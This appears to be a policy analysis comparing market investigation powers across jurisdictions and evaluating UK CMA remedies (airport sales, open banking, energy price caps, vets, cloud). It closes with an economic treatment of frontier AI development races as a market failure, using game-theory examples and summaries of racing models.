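South Africa's test is worded like Britain's but serves broader purposes. Its Competition Commission can open a market inquiry if it has reason to believe that a feature of a market "impedes, distorts or restricts competition". It can also open one to achieve the purposes of the Competition Act, which include promoting employment and a wider spread of ownership. When it assesses an adverse effect on competition, it must consider the impact on small and medium-sized businesses and on firms owned by people whom apartheid disadvantaged.

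Amendments that took effect in 2019 let the Commission impose remedies itself, except for a forced sale, which it must recommend to the Competition Tribunal. An inquiry into online platforms led to orders in 2023 for companies including Booking.com and Google. A separate inquiry into digital platforms and the news media ended in November 2025 with Google committing to provide a package worth 688 million rand over five years.

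South Africa's Parliament wrote social aims into a competition power, whereas a British inquiry group would have to derive them from the word "competition". These aims do not create a general public interest test, because the South African Commission must find an adverse effect on competition before it imposes a remedy.

A 2023 Italian decree allows the competition authority, after a sector inquiry, to act on competition problems that hinder or distort the proper functioning of a market and so harm consumers. The authority may impose any structural or behavioural measure that is necessary and proportionate. Because the power appeared beside rules on air fares for flights to Italy's islands, lawyers disputed whether it applied to other industries. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, advised in January 2024 that it did.

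The Italian test requires both harm to consumers and a competition problem that causes it, two elements that the British consultation discusses separately. It is therefore narrower than the proposed British consumer test. It is arguably narrower than the current British test too, because a British group may remedy harm to competition without proving that customers have already lost anything.

Denmark introduced market investigations in July 2024, and Norway did so a year later. Their tests also depend on conditions that weaken competition, and neither country gave its authority a general mandate over product safety or other public harms. The wording of Iceland's older law comes closer to such a mandate, because it allows the authority to act against circumstances that restrict competition to the detriment of the public. "The public" includes more people than customers, but the harm must still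 come from restricted competition.

### The European Union's New Competition Tool

In June 2020 the European Commission consulted on a power that would have applied across the EU. Its four options differed in whether the power would apply only to dominant companies or to any market with a structural problem, and whether it would cover the whole economy or only certain sectors, such as digital markets. The broadest option, which covered structural problems in any sector, was the closest to the British model.

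The Commission described two kinds of structural problem. A "structural risk for competition" existed where a market had not yet failed but seemed likely to, for example because one platform was about to attract nearly all the users. A "structural lack of competition" existed where a market was already working badly, even if no company had misbehaved. The first kind would have allowed action before the harm occurred, whereas the German test requires a malfunction that has already lasted or recurred.

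By December 2020 the Commission had dropped the separate tool and proposed the Digital Markets Act instead. That law also provides for "market investigations", but their purpose is much narrower. The Commission can use them to identify the large platforms the law covers, consider new obligations for those platforms, and deal with repeated breaches.

Doubts about the EU's legal authority probably contributed to the change. The Commission planned to rely partly on Article 103 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that give effect to the bans on cartels and abuse of dominance. That is an awkward basis for a power meant for cases where nobody has broken either ban. The Commission also planned to use Article 114, which covers measures to make the single market work. A law with specific duties for large digital platforms was easier to defend under Article 114,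 and it met the most urgent political demand.

Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness revived the idea. It suggested using the tool in markets where firms tacitly collude, consumers need more protection, past enforcement has revealed a lasting problem, or economic resilience is weak, for instance because Europe depends on a few suppliers for an essential input.

Resilience is an unusual aim for a competition power. If one factory makes most of Europe's supply of an antibiotic, its prices may be low and its customers satisfied until it closes. An ordinary competition inquiry might find little harm, whereas a resilience inquiry would examine what happens if the factory fails. The proposal therefore comes closer to addressing systemic risk than any of the existing tests, although it still places the problem in the structure of the market. At the end of 2025, the Commission had not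 turned it into draft legislation.

### The tests compared

| Law | Trigger | Whose harm counts | Strongest remedy | Type of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Enterprise Act 2002 | A feature prevents, restricts or distorts competition | Customers, including businesses and future customers, if the harm results from weaker competition | Forced sale | Judicial review in the Competition Appeal Tribunal |
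| Britain, January 2026 proposal | Adverse effect on consumers | Consumers; the position of business customers is unclear | Forced sale | Judicial review in the Competition Appeal Tribunal |
| Germany, section 32f | Significant and continuing malfunctioning of competition | No separate proof of harm to consumers | Forced sale, only for dominant firms or specially designated digital companies | Appeal on facts and law to a higher regional court |
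| South Africa, Competition Act | A feature impedes, restricts or distorts competition | Participants in the market, with special regard to small businesses and firms owned by disadvantaged groups | Forced sale, by order of the Competition Tribunal | Appeal to the Tribunal, which can change the decision |
| Italy, 2023 decree | Competition problems that distort a market and harm consumers | Consumers | Any necessary and proportionate structural measure | Review of lawfulness in the administrative courts |
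| EU, 2020 proposal (never adopted) | Structural risk for competition, or structural lack of it | Mainly consumers, through weaker competition | Structural measures | Review of lawfulness in the EU courts |

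## How market investigation remedies have performed

An inquiry group can find real harm, order a lawful remedy and still fail to improve the market. To tell whether a remedy worked, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it, which is hard when technology, regulation and the economy are also changing. The CMA makes such estimates after the event for only a small subset of its cases (CMA, 2024). The break-up of BAA is the best-measured remedy. For most of the others, the evidence is a count of users, a trial of part of the remedy or a forecast.

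The main investigations took roughly 20 to 28 months to reach a final report, and some remedies needed several more years.

| Investigation | Reference | Final report | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAA airports | March 2007 | March 2009 | Sales of three airports between 2009 and 2013 |
| Payday lending | June 2013 | February 2015 | Order in August 2015 |
| Energy | June 2014 | June 2016 | Price cap for prepayment customers from April 2017 |
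| Retail banking | November 2014 | August 2016 | Order in February 2017, core work substantially complete in 2023 |
| Mobile browsers and cloud gaming | November 2022 | March 2025 | No order |
| Cloud services | October 2023 | July 2025 | No order |
| Veterinary services | May 2024 | March 2026 | Main order in September 2026, first measures from 23 December 2026 |

### The sale of BAA's airports

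BAA owned seven British airports, which handled 62% of the country's air passengers, and it controlled 81% of London's runway capacity. It steered business and long-haul flights to Heathrow, holiday and short-haul flights to Gatwick, and low-cost airlines to Stansted. Because BAA owned all three, it had little to gain if Gatwick took an airline from Heathrow. The Competition Commission found no competition between BAA's airports and required the company to sell Gatwick, Stansted and either Edinburgh or Glasgow.

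BAA sold Gatwick in 2009, Edinburgh in 2012 and Stansted in 2013, with a combined value of £3.8 billion. BAA's court challenges slowed the process. The Competition Commission accepted the final undertakings for Stansted and the Scottish airport in November 2011, more than two and a half years after its report, according to its list of case documents, *BAA airports market investigation*.

The CMA's *BAA airports* (2016) evaluated the result. Its consultants, ICF, compared passenger numbers at the three airports with those at other British airports. If traffic rose by 20% at a sold airport and by 10% at similar airports, ICF would attribute roughly the difference to the sale. ICF also adjusted for long-term trends and lasting differences between airports, and checked whether using different dates or comparison airports changed the estimate.

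ICF estimated that by 2015 the three airports had handled 25 to 34 million more journeys than they would have without the sales, an average increase of 9% to 12%. It valued the gain to passengers, from more routes and lower travel costs, at £295 million, or about £9 to £12 for each extra journey. BAA spent £95 million carrying out the sales, mostly on separate computer systems and advisers' fees. If the gains continued at their 2015 rate of £62 million a year, the total would reach about six times that cost by 2020. This comparison does not account for whether BAA got a fair price for the airports.

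The estimate could be too high or too low. If an airline moved flights from a comparison airport to Stansted, traffic would rise at Stansted and fall at the comparison airport, and the gap would exaggerate the gain to passengers as a whole. The estimate could be too low because the comparison group included Heathrow and Glasgow, which probably worked harder once they had to compete with the airports BAA had sold. When ICF left those two out, the estimated increase rose to as much as 15%.

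The economy and airlines' business models also changed over the same period. A more flexible system of airport regulation took full effect in 2014, but the Competition Commission had recommended changes of that kind, so its effect is partly a result of the same remedies. Of the 28 interested parties the CMA interviewed, 24 thought the sales had improved competition. The CMA was judging its own predecessor's work, although outside consultants did the main calculation. This is good evidence that the sales helped passengers, but weaker evidence of how much they helped.

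The benefits might have been larger with more runways. In 2009 the Competition Commission expected up to two new ones in south-east England, but seven years later the government had approved none. About 30 airlines wanted to fly from Heathrow and another 16 or so from Gatwick, but could not. A full airport has little reason to cut its charges, and an airline cannot threaten to leave if no other airport has space for it.

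BAA kept its airport in Aberdeen, which had no close rival, but had to report financial information about it and consult airlines on investment. The figures showed no clear trend, and the airport questioned whether the requirement had achieved anything. Airlines might still find the information useful in later negotiations.

### Open banking

The retail banking investigation found that the older, larger banks did not have to compete hard for customers and that smaller ones struggled to grow. Few people compared current accounts, and the best account for one customer may be a bad one for someone who goes overdrawn more often. The CMA wanted customers to be able to send their transaction records to an app that could find the cheapest account for the way they bank.

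The CMA's February 2017 order made nine banks set up and pay for a new body, the Open Banking Implementation Entity, to write common technical standards and make them available free of charge. Open Banking Limited, the company that performs this role, lists the nine as AIB, Bank of Ireland, Barclays, Danske Bank, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, NatWest and Santander. The banks also had to appoint a trustee to propose a timetable for the CMA to approve.

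The original timetable was two years, but Open Banking Limited did not announce that the core work was substantially complete until 2023. In *Open Banking Lessons Learned Review*, Baker (2022), a non-executive director of the CMA, found that the CMA had underestimated the time, money, staff and supervision the project would need. Baker attributed this partly to the handover in 2017, when the independent inquiry group that had designed the remedy passed it to the CMA. The CMA had no formal point at which to reconsider the plan, and its senior leaders did not properly review the risks until mid-2020.

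In September 2020, after a complaint, Alison White began an independent investigation into the new body's governance, accounts, procurement and treatment of staff, including allegations of bullying and discrimination. In a report published a year later, White concluded that the trustee had not ensured proper management. White also blamed the organisations that should have been overseeing the body, writing that governance "clearly fell down the cracks between the CMA and the CMA9", meaning the nine banks. The trustee resigned, and the CMA promised new independent directors in its *Update on Open Banking*. The CMA later rewrote the rules on who was responsible for what, as described in its *Updated governance arrangements for Open Banking*.

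The banks paid for a body they did not fully control, and the CMA had to approve its budget and plans. This made sense, because banks with full control could have written standards that were awkward for their rivals to use. But it also made it easy for the banks and the CMA to each assume that the other was supervising the body.

Despite this, many people use open banking. In June 2026, Open Banking Limited counted 18.81 million user connections, 4.2% fewer than a month earlier, and 40.16 million payments. Connections overstate the number of users because someone who uses two apps is counted twice (Open Banking Limited, 2025). Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Impact Report* (2025), which draws on the nine banks' data, gives a better idea of reach. The share of consumers and businesses using open banking rose from 1 in 17 in March 2021 to 1 in 5 in March 2025.

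None of these figures measures the original problem. Someone who uses open banking to pay a tax bill may never have compared current accounts, and large banks could be treating their customers no better than before even if usage is high. Open Banking Limited's *New analysis reveals £43bn annual open banking opportunity for the UK economy* (2026) announced a study of the wider economic effects. TechRound, a technology news site, reported an estimate of £8.3 billion in benefits so far, apparently from the same study. The estimate comes from a model of how cheaper and faster financial decisions might raise output, and the body that published it exists to run open banking.

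The CMA's order also deserves only part of the credit. A working group set up by the Treasury had already recommended a common standard and a body to deliver it, and EU payments law would have made banks open their accounts to other licensed firms anyway. The order added a single standard for all nine banks and a way to enforce it. Without that, app developers might have had to build a different connection for each bank.

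### Payday loans and energy switching

Remedies that give customers better information are cheaper and less intrusive than forced sales, but customers may ignore the information. An early example comes from the CMA's investigation of payday loans, which borrowers usually repay within a few weeks. The CMA found that borrowers rarely compared lenders, and in 2014 it provisionally estimated that weak price competition cost the average customer £30 to £60 a year. Its 2015 order required online lenders to list their loans on at least one price comparison website, and required all payday lenders to give customers a summary of what their borrowing had cost.

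In January 2015, before the CMA had finished its investigation, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced a price cap that limited interest and fees to 0.8% of the loan a day, and the total cost to the amount borrowed. The CMA hoped that comparison sites would push prices below the cap. In 2017, the FCA estimated that its own rules were saving 760,000 borrowers about £150 million a year. The largest lender, Wonga, collapsed in 2018 because of a surge in compensation claims, and the owner of QuickQuid left the British market the following year. These changes make it hard to isolate any effect of the comparison requirement, and by then there were far fewer lenders to compare.

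The energy investigation found that households were paying about £1.4 billion a year more than they would in a fully competitive market. About 70% of the six largest suppliers' customers were on default tariffs and could have saved more than £300 a year by switching.

The CMA ordered suppliers to share the details of customers who had been on a default tariff for more than three years, so that rivals could offer them a better deal. It also recommended that Ofgem, the energy regulator, run trials to find which prompts got people to switch. In one trial, letters showing cheaper offers raised the switching rate from 1% to just under 3%. In another trial in 2018, Ofgem arranged for a company to negotiate a tariff for 50,000 customers and help them move to it. About 22% switched, saving an average of around £300 each, compared with 2.6% who switched in a control group.

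Ofgem compared similar customers who did and did not receive a prompt, so these trials show the effect of a prompt more clearly than any count of users could. Customers were much more likely to switch when most of the work was done for them, but even in the successful trial, nearly four in five did not switch.

The economist Martin Cave, a member of the inquiry group, had dissented in 2016 because he thought such measures would take too long. He wanted a temporary price cap for all households on default tariffs. Parliament adopted a similar view in 2018, and from January 2019 a new cap protected about 11 million households. Cave by then chaired Ofgem, which had to set the cap. When wholesale prices soared in 2021, nearly 30 suppliers failed and most of the cheap deals disappeared, so customers who were prompted to switch had little to switch to.

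The CMA (2017) estimated that its work saved consumers £3.7 billion from 2014 to 2017, with around half coming from its investigations into energy and retail banking and its study of legal services. It made this estimate before Parliament intervened in the energy market, so the figure could not account for that intervention.

### Price controls

The CMA did impose one price cap of its own after the energy investigation, covering about four million households with prepayment meters. These households had fewer tariffs to choose from than others, partly because of the technical limits of older meters, so encouraging them to shop around would have achieved little. The cap took effect in April 2017, and the CMA expected it to save them about £300 million a year, or £75 per household.

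A price cap works without any effort from customers and forces suppliers charging more than the cap to lower their prices. The size of the saving is less certain, because nobody knows what those suppliers would have charged otherwise. The regulator also has to keep estimating the costs of an efficient supplier. Customers gain little if the cap is too high, and suppliers lose money on every household if it is too low. In 2019 the CMA changed its method to follow the one Ofgem was using for the newer cap. The order expired at the end of 2020, and Ofgem then brought prepayment customers into its own scheme.

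A later price control applied to a single seller, Motorola, which owns the Airwave radio network used by Britain's emergency services. The services cannot simply switch to another network, and the CMA found that Motorola could charge more than it would in a competitive market. In 2023 the CMA capped Motorola's charges, which it expected to save about £200 million a year. In a case like this, there is no rival to encourage and nothing for customers to compare, so a price control may be the only remedy that works quickly.

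### Veterinary services

The investigation into vets, which ended in March 2026, led mainly to information remedies, along with a small price control. According to the CMA's *Summary of the final report* (2026), average prices for vet services rose by 63% between 2016 and 2023. Six large groups own about 60% of practices, up from around 10% in 2013. Prices at five of the six were 18.3% higher on average than at independent practices, although their customers were less satisfied.

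The inquiry group found that pet owners at 89% of practices could choose between at least four competing businesses nearby, but did not know enough about prices, treatments or who owned each practice to make much use of that choice. Breaking up the large groups by selling practices to new owners would not have fixed this problem.

The CMA instead told vet practices to publish price lists, disclose who owns them and give written estimates for treatment likely to cost £500 or more, except in emergencies. They will also have to tell pet owners that medicines may be cheaper elsewhere. Many practices charged £30 or more for a written prescription, which discouraged people from buying online, so the CMA capped the fee at £21 for the first medicine and £12.50 for each additional one.

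The Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons, the existing professional regulator, will run a comparison service and monitor compliance, funded by a levy on vet businesses. The CMA estimated the levy at up to £250 per practice for set-up and £450 to £550 a year after that. As with open banking, the industry pays, but the work goes to an organisation that already has staff, rules and a governing council. Baker had recommended that the CMA consider whether existing bodies could offer advice before creating a new one.

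The process has still been slow. The CMA's *Veterinary services for household pets* dates the first call for information to September 2023 and the main order to 22 September 2026. The first measures will bind larger businesses from 23 December 2026. In its guide *Competition and Markets Authority investigation*, the British Veterinary Association expects full implementation by September 2027, four years after the review began.

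Critics doubt that the package is strong enough. The CMA dropped a plan to control the price of vet services and decided that capping profits would be disproportionate, according to MRCVSonline, a veterinary news site. Menon (2026), in *How length of UK 'vets for pets' market probe opened door*, linked the softer result to the length of the investigation, during which the CMA accepted many of the industry's concerns. Reader and Summers, two academics who study the industry, are not convinced that the remedies will make care affordable, according to the University of Glasgow's *Competition law experts respond to CMA investigation into vet bills*.

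It may be difficult to tell who was right. The CMA put the harm to customers at around £1 billion over five years, or £200 million a year. That is about 3% of the £6.7 billion pet owners spent in 2024, and roughly £12 a year for each household with a pet. Prices rose by about 7% a year on average between 2016 and 2023. Even if the remedies removed all the harm, their effect would be less than half of an average year's price increase, and an evaluator could easily mistake it for the effect of a change in vets' pay or the cost of medicines.

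### Cloud services and mobile browsers

In two recent cases the inquiry groups found harm but left the remedy to the CMA's digital markets regime. In the browser investigation, the group objected mainly to Apple's rules for the iPhone, such as the requirement that rival browsers use Apple's engine, the software that turns code into a web page. The CMA designated the mobile businesses of Apple and Google in October 2025, almost three years after the reference. It still has to consult on and justify each rule of conduct it wants to impose.

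The newer digital regime was a reasonable choice because it lets the CMA adjust its rules as products change, while a market investigation usually produces one set of orders. Apple could comply with a detailed order about browser engines and then create the same obstacle in another way. But a group that passes its findings to the CMA's Board cannot make the Board act on them.

The CMA's inquiry group on cloud services was concerned about the positions of Amazon and Microsoft, which each had 30% to 40% of the British market, and about the difficulty of moving data and software between providers. It also found a problem with Microsoft's licences, which could make Microsoft software more expensive to run on a competitor's cloud than on Microsoft's own, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority announced strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* (2026).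 In July 2025 the group recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating both companies for designation.

In March 2026, however, the Board chose not to prioritise investigations into the two companies' cloud services, as Macfarlanes reported in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft had announced changes to give customers more choice, and the CMA planned to review progress after six months. Slaughter and May's *Cloud remains central to CMA's approach* mentions the government's instruction to support economic growth as one factor in the decision.

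The CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, which it regarded as the main remaining concern from the cloud inquiry. The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft* (2026) lists Windows, Office, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot among the products covered. When it opened the case in May, the CMA (2026) said that designation "does not assume wrongdoing".

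On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. On the same day it concluded that Amazon and Microsoft could do more to improve choice in cloud services, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). In November it asked developers for evidence about the systems that control who can log in to a cloud service, and about Kubernetes, a program for running software across many machines. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), updated on 2 December, contains the responses to its proposal on Microsoft. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027.

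That is 40 months after the cloud reference. Even if the CMA designates Microsoft, it will still need to decide which rules to impose, and the designation will not cover Amazon. Both companies have made some changes, perhaps to avoid something worse, but so far the investigation has not placed a binding duty on either.

### The £5 billion estimate

The UK government relied on a much broader figure when it proposed its reforms. It said the CMA estimated that its markets work had "delivered over £5 billion of direct consumer benefits" between 2021/22 and 2023/24. The unrounded estimate is £5,294 million (about £1,765 million a year), which is almost two-thirds of the benefits the CMA claimed for all its work in that period.

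For a typical case, the CMA multiplies three numbers:

- the annual sales affected by the remedy
- the price increase, or equivalent loss of quality, that the remedy should remove
- the number of years the problem would otherwise have lasted

It then reduces the value of later years by 3.5% a year. For example, suppose customers spend £1 billion a year in a market, the remedy is expected to lower prices by 2%, and the problem would otherwise have lasted five years. Customers would save £20 million a year, or about £93 million in total with discounting from the second year. If the true price effect were 1%, the benefit would be half as large.

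The CMA makes these calculations as soon as a case ends, so they are almost entirely forecasts. The CMA acknowledges this, and Britain told the OECD the same. The CMA occasionally revises a figure later, as it did for investment consultants. An outside economist reviews the estimates for individual cases, but the CMA does not publish them. For 2023/24, the CMA asked the reviewer to check the calculations and their consistency, but not the case teams' assumptions, which determine most of the result.

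The total also covers much more than market investigations. The largest item came from a market study of road fuel, which could recommend changes but not order them. The second largest was the Airwave price control, and a study of housebuilding also contributed a large share. According to the CMA, the mobile ecosystems study, which led to the browser investigation, was among the largest contributors in 2022/23. The CMA designated Apple and Google more than two years later.

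For road fuel, the CMA recommended a scheme called Fuel Finder, under which petrol stations would publish their prices so that drivers could find the cheapest. It estimated the scheme's benefit by applying the rise in supermarkets' profit margins on fuel to the whole market. But the government did not make the necessary regulations until December 2025. Supermarkets' margins had averaged 8.4% in the first half of that year, compared with 4% in 2017, according to the CMA (2025). The CMA's *Fuel margins remain "persistently high"* found that retailers' operating costs did not explain the increase.

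By August 2026, Fuel Finder was working, and its registered retailers sold 99% of Britain's road fuel. The CMA (2026) was still concerned about weak competition, though conflict in the Middle East had disrupted fuel prices and made a before-and-after comparison difficult. The forecast may still prove right over a longer period, but it was inaccurate to describe the benefit as "delivered" because drivers had not received it by the end of the years for which the CMA counted it.

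Some features of the method make the total too low. The CMA leaves out benefits it cannot measure reliably, describes its assumptions as cautious, and scales down estimates when it doubts that anyone will carry out a recommendation. However, the published ratio of 23 to 1 compares the benefits of all the CMA's work only with the CMA's own running costs. It omits what firms spend on compliance, which for open banking included the cost of a new organisation.

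The newest estimate has the same limits. For the three years to 2025/26, the CMA (2026) puts the expected benefits of its markets work at £1,567 million a year. These figures are useful for deciding which cases deserve attention, but they are poor evidence that past remedies worked.

### When remedies have worked

The more successful remedies changed what a few firms did rather than relying on millions of customers to change their habits. Once Gatwick had a separate owner, it had its own reasons to attract airlines, without prompting from a regulator. The prepayment cap protected people who never looked at their tariff. The energy letters worked only if each customer read them, compared offers and switched. The negotiated tariff did better because it left customers with only one decision. The vets package might do better for a similar reason, since it gives owners a written estimate when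 they are choosing a treatment.

How well a remedy works also depends on whether competition has room to grow. Full runways limited the gains from the airport sales, and a comparison site for payday loans was of little use once most lenders had left the market. An inquiry group can sometimes foresee such limits by asking whether customers who want to leave would have another supplier to switch to, and whether that depends on someone else's decision, such as planning permission for a runway.

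Remedies that continue for years need an organisation to run them. After a forced sale the regulator can mostly withdraw, but a technical standard needs somebody to update it, check that firms follow it and deal with complaints. Open banking nearly failed over this. The prepayment cap was easier to run because Ofgem already knew the industry and could take over when the CMA's order expired. Where no suitable regulator exists, the inquiry group has to design one along with the remedy, and Baker's review suggests deciding who will supervise the new body before the work starts.

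A slow process does less damage in a market that changes slowly. The last BAA sale, of Stansted in 2013, came six years after the reference, but the airport was still recognisably the one the Competition Commission had investigated. Software can change completely in that time. The digital markets regime is meant to address this by letting the CMA revise its rules, but the cloud case shows that flexible powers help little if the regulator takes years to use them.

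Most of these remedies also aimed to change something measurable, such as passenger numbers, prices or how many customers switched, so it was possible to tell when they were failing, even if the CMA did not always check. A remedy meant to prevent rare accidents would be much harder to judge. Suppose an order cuts the annual chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. Over five years there would probably be no disaster with or without the order, so an evaluator would have to rely on indirect signs, such as how many dangerous faults the firms found and fixed.

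## Racing as a market failure

Three failures can each leave frontier developers doing too little testing, and people often run them together under the name of a race:

- Buyers cannot see how safe a product is, so a developer gains little by making it safer.
- An accident would harm people who neither make nor buy the product, and the developer would not pay for most of that harm.
- Every developer would prefer all of them to hold back, but none will do so first.

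### Buyers, outsiders and rivals

Customers struggle to judge how safe an AI system is, and may care more about what it can do, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The paper compares AI with medicines, where companies also compete hard to be first but rarely cut corners on safety. Drug makers have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell a drug, they face huge legal claims if it does harm, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a good record. AI developers face much weaker versions of these pressures.

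Publishing comparable test results would help with risks to buyers themselves. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' emails wants to know whether the model might leak account details. The bank has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen.

If someone used an AI model to make a pathogen, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company that developed the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of problem a typical market failure, because a company's own costs don't include all of its product's costs to society. Companies have even less reason to invest in safety when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer with no rivals would have the same weak incentive to make its models safe.

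Courts could in principle make developers pay for the harm they cause. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung doubt that this would be enough. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI system helped the thief, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. If a developer is worth £100 billion and an accident would cost £1 trillion, the £900 billion it could not pay gives it no extra financial reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, so that insurers would insist on minimum precautions.

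The coordination failure is between developers. Askell and colleagues (2019), quoted in Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), described it as a situation in which all would be better off cooperating but each believes it should defect. Developers in this position would welcome a rule that bound all of them, but they would oppose it if their only problem were that they do not pay for harm to outsiders.

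### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two labs compete for a prize of 100, and testing a model properly costs a lab 10. If both test or both skip testing, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lab that skips while the other tests gets to market sooner and has a 70% chance. A catastrophe would cost society 5,000, and its chance is 1% if both test, 2% if one skips and 3% if both skip.

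Society does better if both labs test. Expected harm falls from 150 to 50, a saving of 100 for 20 in testing costs.

The labs' own interests depend on how much of the harm falls on them. If each bears 2% of it, a catastrophe costs each lab 100. When both test, each expects 50 from the prize, pays 10 for testing and loses 1 to the risk of catastrophe, which leaves 39. The other results follow in the same way:

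| | Each lab bears 2% of the harm | Each lab bears 20% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 39 each | 30 each |
| One skips | 68 for the lab that skips, 18 for the other | 50 for the lab that skips, 0 for the other |
| Both skip | 47 each | 20 each |

At 2%, both labs are better off if neither tests. They would not want even an enforceable agreement to test, so the only argument for an order is the harm to other people.

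At 20%, both labs would rather both test than both skip, but a promise to test will not hold because each lab does better by skipping, whatever the other does. Skipping raises a lab's result from 30 to 50 if the other tests, and from 0 to 20 if the other skips. The labs therefore need a binding agreement or an order to reach the result they both prefer.

Each lab would want an agreement not to skip once it bears more than 10% of the harm. Without an agreement, skipping gains a lab 30 (10 in savings and 20 from better odds of winning) and adds 50 in expected harm, so a lab would stop only if it bore more than 60% of the harm. Two labs dividing the harm cannot both bear that much, so even a rule that made them pay for all of it, half each, would leave both skipping. Charging each lab for all the risk it adds would work better, because a lab that skipped would then owe 50 to gain 30. However,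 a lab competing for a prize of 100 probably cannot pay for damage of 5,000.

Better-informed buyers could also change the result. If they could see which lab had tested, and avoided the lab that hadn't enough to cut its chance of winning from 70% to 40%, testing would be each lab's best choice in both versions, whatever its rival did.

It is unclear which version is closer to the truth. A lab worth 100 could lose at most 100, or 2% of the harm. But the people who run it might also die in a catastrophe, or care about others who would, and so act as if the lab's share were much larger. It is a separate question whether British competition law would count the harm in either version.

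### What the formal models add

The example fixes the number of labs and assumes each chooses only once. Economists and AI researchers have built models that relax these assumptions, starting with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

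Suppose capability also ranges from 0 to 1, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. If every team knows every team's capability, the chances rise to 67% and 83%, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its safety level to stay in front.

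The first result has an exception. Adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper, qualifies the second result by finding that learning about rivals can raise or lower the risk. Teams may cut corners if they discover they are close together, but they have less reason to compete if they discover a wide gap.

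Information can also help when firms can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Running ahead of that research exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. If a firm can hide its latest capabilities until it releases them, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Frontier developers release new models several times a year and watch one another closely, so this setup seems more realistic than a race in which each team chooses once. It suggests that requiring developers to disclose what their unreleased models can do would probably help sustain restraint.

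Fudenberg and Koh find that whether firms race also depends on the size of the risk. Firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, each has too much to lose to keep racing. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

An earlier paper by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), describes firms that want to stop if, and only if, their rival stops. This differs from the 20% version of the example, where a lab would skip testing even if it knew the other would test. Firms that want to match each other need a reliable way to check on each other, and a penalty may be unnecessary. They also need some trust, because if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, both carry on until disaster strikes.

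*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the fear of coming second leads players to deploy early however large the catastrophe might be. The disagreement seems to be about whether a firm that stops can get its rival to stop too, and so perhaps prevent a disaster. If the rival will carry on regardless, the cautious firm gives up the prize and still faces much of the danger.

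### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the contest for a commercial prize from the harm that each lab's speed does to the others. The model follows three labs from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months when the labs race, and would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff.

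| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three labs race | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the risk its own research creates for the industry, but still competes for the prize | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize, but each lab counts only a third of the risk it creates | 12% |
| A common rule sets one pace for all | 6% |

The contest explains 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule when Gan removes the two forces in one order and 39% in the other, or about 65% on average. The shares differ because the two forces reinforce each other.

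These percentages are weak evidence about real companies. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share falls to 44%. Still, the labs would choose to go much more slowly under a common rule, even though the model leaves out harm to everyone else. Counting that harm would strengthen the case for slowing down.

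The model also suggests that if labs were required to do more safety work, they would offset part of the benefit by doing more research. If a rule made every lab raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. That would leave no computing power for serving customers, whose payments the model ignores, so a real developer would probably offset less of the benefit. But an inquiry group would have to consider whether developers that had to test more would make up the time elsewhere.

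Gan applies this point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies accepted safety controls and audits, but the accord imposes no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan's model therefore predicts no slowdown, because audits do not reduce what a lab gains by arriving early.

Competition authorities usually try to help new firms enter a market, but Gan's figures suggest that doing so at the frontier could make racing worse. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) also suggests that developers in a concentrated market might take more account of safety risks. But it warns that reliance on one or a few models could spread a single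 weakness across the economy, and that dominant developers could gain more influence over their regulators. A common rule for several developers would avoid a choice between the dangers of racing and those of concentration.

### Signs that rivals affect conduct

Some developers have said in their safety policies that their safeguards may depend on what their rivals do. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

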